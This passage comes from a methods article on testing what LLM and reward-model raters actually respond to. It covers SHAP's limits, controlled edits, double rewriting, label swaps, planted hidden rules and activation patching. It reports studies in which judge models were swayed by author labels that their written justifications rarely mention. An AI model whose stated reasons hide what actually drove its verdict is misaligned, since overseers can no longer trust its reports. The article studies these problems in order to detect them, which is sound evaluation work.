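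To avoid this, Hoffman multiplies each weight by the feature's own correlation with the judgments and divides by R². The second feature then gets zero. Hoffman also concludes that a feature the person ignored couldn't get credit just by correlating with one the person used. That is correct if the model includes the feature the person used, measured without error. But in the accuracy example with a reliability of 0.7, Hoffman's formula still gives length 19% of the credit.

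### What attributions can reveal about a response

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a different problem, which arises even when the analyst wants to understand only the model that SHAP explains. They ask whether someone can use an attribution to infer how the model's output would respond to a small change in a feature. They prove that, in the worst case, this is no better than random guessing. The result holds under three conditions:

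- The attributions satisfy efficiency and linearity, as Shapley values do.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, such as those that a neural network can represent.
- The baseline includes items outside the small neighbourhood in which the feature changes.

Suppose two surrogates use length as their only feature. Both predict 7.0 for a 500-word essay, and they make the same predictions for every essay in the background sample, with an average of 6.0. SHAP therefore gives length an attribution of +1.0 for both. But one surrogate predicts 7.2 for 550 words and the other predicts 6.8, so the attribution cannot show whether adding 50 words would raise or lower the prediction. If the average prediction were also 7.0, the attribution would be zero for both, although both predictions would still change with length.

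The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be linear, because the direction of a feature's effect is then easy to recover from its attribution. But the accuracy example used a linear surrogate and was still misleading about the rater. Even after correctly reading how the surrogate responds to length, we still have to infer how the rater responds to it.

In tests on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues found that inferences from attributions were often close to random. They recommend choosing a specific question and evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. An analyst can easily change the length value in a surrogate's input and record the new predictions, but finding out how the rater itself responds requires changing the text and running the rater again.

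*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a single explanation narrows down the possible models. It calls an explanation informative if the set of models consistent with both the prediction and the explanation is less complex than the set consistent with the prediction alone. By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it is informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

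This limit matters most to someone who receives only the explanation, such as a student with a list of attributions for one essay. An analyst who has the surrogate can inspect its predictions for any combination of features, so the surrogate's complexity is less of an obstacle.

### Explaining the wrong model

Sometimes a study applies SHAP to a model that isn't a surrogate for the rater. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) had GPT-4o label 1,825 LeetCode programming problems as easy, medium or hard. They also trained a LightGBM model to predict LeetCode's own labels, and used SHAP to explain that model. LightGBM was right for 86% of the problems and GPT-4o for 37.75%. GPT-4o called 321 of the 385 hard problems easy.

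SHAP showed that LightGBM relied heavily on the maximum input size and the acceptance rate (the share of submitted solutions that pass). Tabib and Deedar conclude that GPT-4o "appears to underweight or ignore such information". But they had removed or paraphrased the numerical information in GPT-4o's prompts, so GPT-4o never saw the acceptance rates. The SHAP values also explain LightGBM's predictions of LeetCode's labels, so they are not evidence of why GPT-4o chose its own labels.

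A surrogate for GPT-4o would have to predict GPT-4o's labels. The researchers could test whether GPT-4o ignores input sizes by including them in the prompt and then changing them. Their results do show that GPT-4o, given only the text, greatly underestimated the difficulty of these problems.

Tabib and Deedar also had GPT-4o write 385 hard problems with large inputs and tight constraints. When GPT-4o later labelled them, it called 384 medium. If the constraints were still in the text, they may have made GPT-4o rate these problems as harder than LeetCode's. But the two sets also differ in wording and origin, so this comparison can't show whether GPT-4o responds to constraints.

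### Using proxies and misusing them

A proxy can be useful even if the rater ignores it. Dillon and colleagues point out that a finance team forecasting revenue can use the link between bug reports and renewals, because it needs only accurate predictions. Similarly, a formula can predict how students will be rated without describing how an admissions committee judged them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reports that an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated at 0.48 with later faculty ratings of students, while the admissions committee's own assessments correlated at only 0.19.

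A model fitted to a person's judgments can also be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when this happens for clinicians. One advantage is that the model applies its weights consistently.

Proxies can also help identify ratings that need review. If length usually predicts a rater's scores, a very high rating for a short essay is worth checking. The importance of cohesion for the Conventions scores was likewise a good reason to investigate those models further.

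Acting on a proxy as if it were a criterion can do harm. Suppose a school sees length ranked first in the original accuracy example and tries to make the ratings fairer by subtracting 0.6 points for every standard deviation of length. The ratings' correlation with accuracy falls from 1 to 0.8, and of two equally accurate answers, the longer one now gets the lower rating. Deleting a rubric item because it has low importance can also do harm, for example if the item protects against dangerous advice that happened to be rare in the sample.

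Advice to students can go wrong in the same way. The surrogate that uses only length predicts that an answer one standard deviation longer will score 0.6 points higher, but this rater would give no credit for the extra words. If the padding introduced mistakes, the rating would fall. Widespread padding would also make length a worse predictor. If the correlation between length and accuracy fell from 0.6 to 0.2 while the average and spread of lengths stayed the same, the old surrogate's R² would fall from 0.36 to −0.12, which is worse than predicting the average rating for every answer.

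## Testing a suspected criterion by changing the text or planting a rule

In the accuracy-and-length example, length predicted the ratings even though the rater ignored it. If the analyst had never measured accuracy, further analysis of the same ratings would not have revealed this. But the analyst could have lengthened the answers without making them more accurate, had them rated again, and seen that the ratings did not change. This test needs only black-box access.

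### Running a controlled edit

Suppose SHAP ranks citation count first, and answers with more citations get higher attributions. The analyst can test whether citations are a criterion in six steps:

1. Write down in advance which property will change, the expected direction, and the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.
2. Draw a random sample of the rated items that have citations, and make a copy of each without them.
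3. Measure every feature again on both versions. Citation count should have changed and the others should have stayed about the same. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should also read some of the pairs.
4. Make another copy of each item with a harmless change of about the same size.
5. Have the rater score every version several times, in separate calls with the same prompt and settings. If the rater compares pairs, show each pair in both orders.
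6. Report the average change with its confidence interval, next to the average change for the harmless edit.

For essay $i$, let $d_i$ be the average rating of the edited version minus the average rating of the original. The estimated effect is the mean of $d_i$ over all $n$ essays, and its standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. If 200 essays lose an average of 0.30 points and $s$ is 0.80, the standard error is 0.057 and the 95% interval for the loss is 0.19 to 0.41 points.

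The differences vary partly because the edit matters more to some essays than to others, and partly because the ratings are noisy. If the true effects have standard deviation $\tau$, each rating has noise $\sigma$, and each version gets $k$ ratings, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(d_i)=\tau^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{k}.$$

With $\tau$ and $\sigma$ both at 0.5 and a budget of 400 calls, 40 essays with five ratings per version give a standard error of 0.094, while 200 essays with one rating per version give 0.061. Adding essays therefore reduces the standard error of the average more than adding repeats does. Repeats are still needed to measure the noise and find out which essays' ratings changed.

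A pairwise rater should be shown each pair in both orders, because many such raters favour an answer for its position. Suppose a rater picks the edited version 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55%, a slight preference for the edit, but testing only one order would have given 70% or 40%. If the rater normally scores answers one at a time, the test should also present them one at a time, since showing two versions side by side draws attention to a difference that the rater might otherwise overlook.

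The effect can also depend on the starting text. In the four-rating example from the first section, adding citations raised the short answer's rating by 1.0 point and the long answer's by 1.5. An average over both would be correct but match neither, so the effect is worth reporting separately for important kinds of item.

### Changing one property and nothing else

An analyst can delete citations or swap a date with a simple rule. Changing the tone or confidence of an answer requires rewriting it, and most researchers now use a language model for this. For each edit, *VoirDire* (2026) specifies the property and passage to change, the rule for making the change, and the conditions the result must meet. To shorten Yelp reviews, for example, it instructs the model to remove only redundancy and filler and to keep every fact, number, name and claim.

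Chen and colleagues, who predicted human votes from the surface form of responses, used even stricter instructions. They had a model rewrite scientific sentences to claim more than the evidence supported. The model could widen only one aspect of the claim, could not change the facts or style, and had to keep the length within a set percentage of the original.

The edit must also do what the analyst intended. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. Researchers changed responses so that the verdict on a criterion should reverse, but the rater reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The rater may often have failed to detect whether a response met the criterion. The researchers acknowledge that some changed responses may also not have reversed the evidence, and that some criteria may have been ambiguous. Independently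 checking the edited texts would help distinguish these explanations.

Length is especially hard to isolate because lengthening an answer also changes its content. The extra words may repeat a point, add an example or qualify a claim, and a rater may treat these differently. An analyst who pads answers with repetition should report that the test measures the effect of repetition.

### Comparing the edit with a harmless one

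A rating may change because the rater reacts to almost any change in its prompt. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased the questions without changing the meaning, it changed 14.1% of its answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the 14.9% on its own doesn't show gender bias.

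They recommend comparing the targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, since larger changes tend to have larger effects. With this comparison, they repeated 120 tests based on an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice. Only five were significant, and about six would be expected by chance at a 5% threshold. The method can still find real effects, since it detected clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from their biographies.

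The share of changed answers also ignores direction. An edit that raises 15% of ratings and an edit that raises 7.5% and lowers 7.5% both change 15% of answers, but only the first has much effect on the average. For ratings on a scale, the average change is therefore more informative. A paraphrase may shift the average too, for example by improving the prose, so the analyst should subtract the paraphrase's effect from the targeted edit's effect on each item.

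Added text needs a similar control. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied why old and new versions of the same model scored research proposals differently. They gave both versions the same facts about each proposal, then repeated the test with irrelevant facts in the same format, which let them separate the effect of the content from the effect of the format. After allowing for the irrelevant facts, they found that the content of the proposal facts changed the gap between versions by −0.09 standard deviations, with an interval of −0.19 to 0.01.

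### Rewriting twice

Even with careful instructions, language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem with reward models, which score responses and are mainly used to train other language models. They asked GPT-4o to change whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not matter to the reward. One review was full of typos, and GPT-4o corrected them without being asked:

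| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten back | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the rating by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because GPT-4o had corrected the typos in both. RATE always compares the two rewrites and averages the result over many items.

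Let $b$ be the score of a text without the property, $\tau$ the true effect of adding the property, and $c$ the effect of everything else that the rewriter changes. A single rewrite and a double rewrite then give

$$\underbrace{(b+\tau+c)-b}_{\text{single}}=\tau+c,\qquad \underbrace{(b+\tau+c)-(b+c)}_{\text{double}}=\tau.$$

Rewriting twice works if the rewriter's side effects are the same, on average, whether it adds or removes the property, and if they add the same amount to the score with or without the property. If the side effects add $c_1$ to the score when the rewriter adds the property and $c_0$ when it removes it, the result is $\tau+c_1-c_0$. A request for a longer answer may bring in new examples, and a request for a shorter one may remove them. Rewriting twice would then still mix the effect of length with that of the examples.

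Reber and colleagues tested the method by adding typos to a growing share of the words in reviews that began with a vowel. As the share grew, the vowel's estimated effect increased with single rewrites but stayed near zero with double rewrites. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

Reber and colleagues then compared RATE with the naive approach, which subtracts the average reward of short responses from that of long ones. For several leading reward models, the naive approach gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That fits the accuracy-and-length example, although nobody knows the true effect of length on these models. But such comparisons can't fully explain length bias in language-model raters, since padding affected the ratings of two of the four models in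 Soumik's test.

Later methods try to prevent side effects instead of cancelling them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) finds the passage that shows the property and then guides the edit to that passage. It compared these edits with untargeted ones and with plain requests to add or remove the property, using 50 pairs of responses. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored how well each edit changed the property and preserved the rest. GPT-5-mini also wrote the edits, so its scores are weaker evidence than GPT-4.1-mini's. An analyst can combine the two approaches by making local edits and then reversing them with the same model.

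### Swapping labels and reading the reasons

Changing a label avoids the rewriting problem because the response stays the same. Marioriyad and colleagues, whose date labels appeared in the first section, also labeled each response with a supposed author. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, and measured how much each model's choices shifted when they swapped the labels, as they had for the dates.

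On creative texts, every model favoured the response labelled as human over the one labelled as a language model's. The shift ranged from 7 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3. These source labels appeared in at most 2% of any model's justifications, on creative texts or factual questions. An "expert" label had a larger effect, with GPT-4o favouring an expert over an unknown source by 18 points on factual questions, compared with 7 for an ordinary human.

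Other labels show that a written reason can mislead in both directions:

| Rater and task | Labels | Shift in percentage points | Justifications that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, creative texts | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3, creative texts | Human or language model | 45 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o, creative texts | Human or language model | 16 | 0% |
| Gemma 3, factual questions | Black or white author | 0 | 25% |
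| Qwen3, factual questions | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

In its justifications, Qwen3 rarely mentioned education, which had a huge effect on its ratings, and often mentioned ethnicity, which had little or no effect. An analyst who searched the justifications for bias would have suspected the ethnicity label instead of the education label.

The study gives no confidence intervals, but one can estimate them from the design. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval is at best about 35 to 55 points for a shift of 45 points, and about 1 to 11 for a shift of 6. The shifts are also net figures. If swapping the labels moves 12 verdicts towards "human" and 6 away from it, the net shift is 6 points, although 18% of the verdicts changed.

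*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) added a placebo to this kind of test. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have been preferred. The raters saw each pair without labels, with labels that named a language model or older summarising software as the source, with those labels swapped, and with credible-looking badges that carried no information.

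With a standard prompt and the unswapped labels, all five models got the maximum anchoring score of 1.00. Three also got about 1.00 with the meaningless badges. But this score is the share of movement that goes in the label's direction, so it doesn't show how many verdicts moved. If a label changes only one verdict in 100, and that verdict moves in the label's direction, the score is still 1.00.

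When the researchers swapped the labels, the score fell to about zero, which they take as a sign that the models resisted misleading labels. But a rater cannot tell which of two paraphrases has the "true" label, so if it responds to the content of the labels, it should follow them in both arrangements. The presence of labels, whatever their content, may have pushed the models towards the same summary. The absolute number of verdicts that moved in each direction would help to settle this.

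The explanations changed even when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues measured the distance between each explanation and the one written without labels, where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite. The averages were 0.75 to 0.81, which seem too high. By the study's formula, a distance of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is unlikely for two defences of the same verdict. When the researchers padded a summary instead of labelling it, the distance was only 0.14 to 0.18 with the standard prompt.

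The researchers' proposed remedy is to have the model write notes on each summary, with quotations, before it scores anything. In one test, they showed the raters swapped labels and then revealed the true ones. With the standard prompt, 76% to 85% of the verdicts changed after the reveal, compared with 5% to 22% when the notes came first. The raters may have changed some verdicts because they were asked to look again, whatever the labels said. The study has no confidence intervals, so small differences between its models mean little.

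### Planting a rule with a known answer

A controlled edit tests one property. To measure how often a SHAP analysis finds the right property, the analyst needs a model whose rules are known, and can get one by planting the rules. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, did this with three GPT models and two Llama models. The models wrote explanations of topics in climate, health and gender equality, and did not rate anything.

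Each model first scored every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, positive or interdisciplinary it was. A program then added a hidden instruction whenever a topic's scores met a condition. There were three sets of rules:

- Very common topics got explanations of several paragraphs, and all others got one sentence.
- Uncommon topics that were at least moderately positive got long explanations. If they were clearly positive, the model also had to frame them negatively and subjectively.
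- The third set kept these rules and also required convoluted language for topics with an interdisciplinarity score of 1, 3 or 5.

Sovrano measured the effects on the explanations' length, readability, subjectivity and other properties, giving 14 pairs of a trigger and an effect. For each pair, a ranking's score is the reciprocal of the highest rank held by a feature in the trigger, so first place scores 1, second 1/2 and third 1/3. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. "At the first place" means that lower ranks count as zero, so the average is the fraction of pairs in which a feature in the trigger came first.

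Global SHAP scored 0.42 for each GPT model and 0.33 for each Llama model, measured by how often its top feature was relevant to the planted rule. The scores rise to between 0.44 and 0.60 if the top three places count. A random ranking of 11 features would put a relevant one first in 9% of cases if the rule's trigger used one feature and 27% if it used three. SHAP did better than chance, but its top feature was irrelevant to the rule more than half the time.

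The study's breakdown by type of rule suggests that the SHAP scores cover 12 pairs instead of 14. The scores equal 5/12 and 4/12 if the first set of rules counts as one pair instead of three. Commonality was the only trigger, but on that reading SHAP ranked it first only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It ranked second for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fourth for the larger Llama model and seventh for the smaller one.

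The test was in some ways easier than a study of a real rater, because every trigger was on the feature list and SHAP used the same scores that the program had used to decide when to add the instruction, so there was no measurement error. It was also harder in some ways, because the models may not have followed the instructions fully and still had their own habits. In the smaller Llama model, commonality and length had an association of only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 in GPT-4o mini. The score of 0.42 therefore can't be used as an error rate for SHAP studies of raters.

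Sovrano also introduced RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP importances to guide a search for explicit rules, such as "uncommon and positive topics get longer explanations". Its top rule matched the planted one, including the thresholds, for an average of 57% of the pairs, compared with 31% for RuleFit, an older method. For rules involving interdisciplinarity, RuleSHAP's match rate was only 40%. Sovrano treats the extracted rules as hypotheses that still need testing with targeted edits.

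An analyst can test whether a SHAP analysis would detect a known criterion by adding a rule to the grading instructions, such as "take off one point if the answer has no citations". Removing only the citations from some answers and having them rated again can confirm that the rule affects the ratings. The analyst then has all the items rated under the new instructions and repeats the analysis. Citations should move up the feature importance ranking. If they don't, the analysis would probably also miss a criterion the rater already uses that affects ratings about as much. If they do, the result is weaker evidence that the analysis can find unknown criteria, because the analyst already knew to measure citations.

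### Rules drawn from a rater's decisions

SHAP gives each feature a number, but a rater may apply rules with exceptions. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents GloVE, a method that turns many decisions into a short set of such rules. The paper applies it to Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two models that label prompts as harmful or harmless.

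For each prompt, a separate language model proposes reasons for both possible decisions. LIME varies the words of the prompt to find which ones influenced the decision, and another language model keeps only the reasons that these words support. In one example, a rater called a question about cutting the heads off fish harmful. The explanation was that the question mentions cutting off heads, even though the context is cooking. GloVE then groups similar reasons from different prompts and gives each group a general label. A fact-checking program selects the label that follows from the most reasons in the group.

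The rules reproduced 71% to 98% of Granite Guardian's decisions, depending on the dataset, and 57% to 97% of LlamaGuard's. The highest figures come from datasets made up of harmful prompts, where a rule that labeled everything harmful would also do well. On XSTest, which includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, the rules reproduced 74% of Granite Guardian's decisions and 60% of LlamaGuard's. The rules were also hard to use. In a study with 18 people, those who read GloVE's rules correctly predicted 60% of a rater's decisions, compared with 58% for those who read rules from an older method.

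GloVE's "despite" clauses can point to exceptions that a global importance score would hide. But "verified" here means only that influential words support a reason and that a general label fits the reasons under it. Neither check involves changing the reason and getting a new decision from the rater. An analyst could test the fish example by removing the mention of cooking, or replacing "cut off the heads" with "prepare", and seeing whether the label changes.

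### Tracing a rating inside an open-weight rater

With access to a model's weights, researchers can also trace how an edit affects its internal computation. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied Themis and Prometheus, open-weight raters with about 8 and 7 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to insert a single error, such as a misspelling, a wrong tense or a swapped name, into a news summary. The raters then scored the clean and corrupted versions from 1 to 5.

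The researchers then ran the rater on the corrupted summary again, but replaced its activations at one point in the network with those from the clean summary. The effect of this replacement is

$$\frac{X_{\text{patched}}-X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}}-X_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $X$ can be the expected rating. If the clean summary gets 4.0, the corrupted one gets 2.0 and the replacement brings the rating back to 3.5, the effect is 0.75. That point in the network then carries much of the information about the error.

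Both models process the text through 32 layers in sequence. Below about layer 15, attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, compares the error with other text and passes the result to the end of the prompt. Later layers turn this result into a rating, which first becomes readable around layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. A second set of news summaries showed the same depths. The last layer pushes towards the final rating in Themis and partly against it in Prometheus.

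Vasava and Jiang conclude that the raters follow a structured process instead of an ad hoc mapping from surface features. Their experiments support this for the errors they inserted. But the two summaries in each pair differed by one small error, so they were nearly the same length, and the comparison can't show whether length also affects the ratings. Vasava and Jiang also kept only the pairs whose rating changed, which leaves out every error the rater missed.

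Some of the findings about Themis don't require access to the weights. Themis gave a 2 to summaries with swapped names and a 4 to those with tense errors, and anyone could run the same pairs through a closed rater to measure how much each error lowers its rating. Finding where the rater represents an error requires white-box access, which only the developer can give for models such as GPT-4o or Claude.

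### Combining SHAP with the edit

The combination of a feature's importance and the result of a controlled edit suggests what to conclude and what to do next:

| SHAP importance | Effect of the edit | Most likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | The feature is a criterion, at least for items like these | Report the effect of the edit as well as the SHAP value |
| High | No | The feature is a proxy | Look for the criterion that goes along with it |
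| Low | Yes | The feature is a criterion that rarely varies, is poorly measured or has opposite effects on different items | Keep it in the rubric, and estimate its effect for each kind of item |
| Low | No | The feature is probably not a criterion | Stop, unless it may matter in rare cases that the sample didn't include |

The answer is "yes" if the whole interval for the effect, after subtracting the harmless edit's effect, lies beyond the smallest effect that matters, and "no" if the whole interval falls short of it. If the smallest effect that matters is 0.1 points and the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.40, the test is inconclusive and the analyst needs more items.

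A feature can be both a criterion and a proxy. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.5 more points for an answer with 100 extra words, but adding 100 words of padding raises the rating by only 0.15. The rater responds to length, but most of the predicted difference comes from other things that longer answers tend to have, so students should be told that 100 words of padding add 0.15 points.

Before calling a feature a proxy, the analyst should rule out other reasons why editing it had no effect. Deleting citations may change nothing if the reference list remains. An essay that already has the top score can't rise. Some raters also use very little of their scale. Zhang and Yang found that Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, although the number of defects it listed still helped to separate sound proposals from flawed ones. An edit could easily change the defects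 this model lists without changing the score.

Analysts who edit only the features at the top of a SHAP chart will miss effects like those of the source labels, because ordinary essays don't contain such labels. It makes sense to use some of the tests on properties that the rater should ignore, such as the author's name or supposed education, whatever their SHAP rank.
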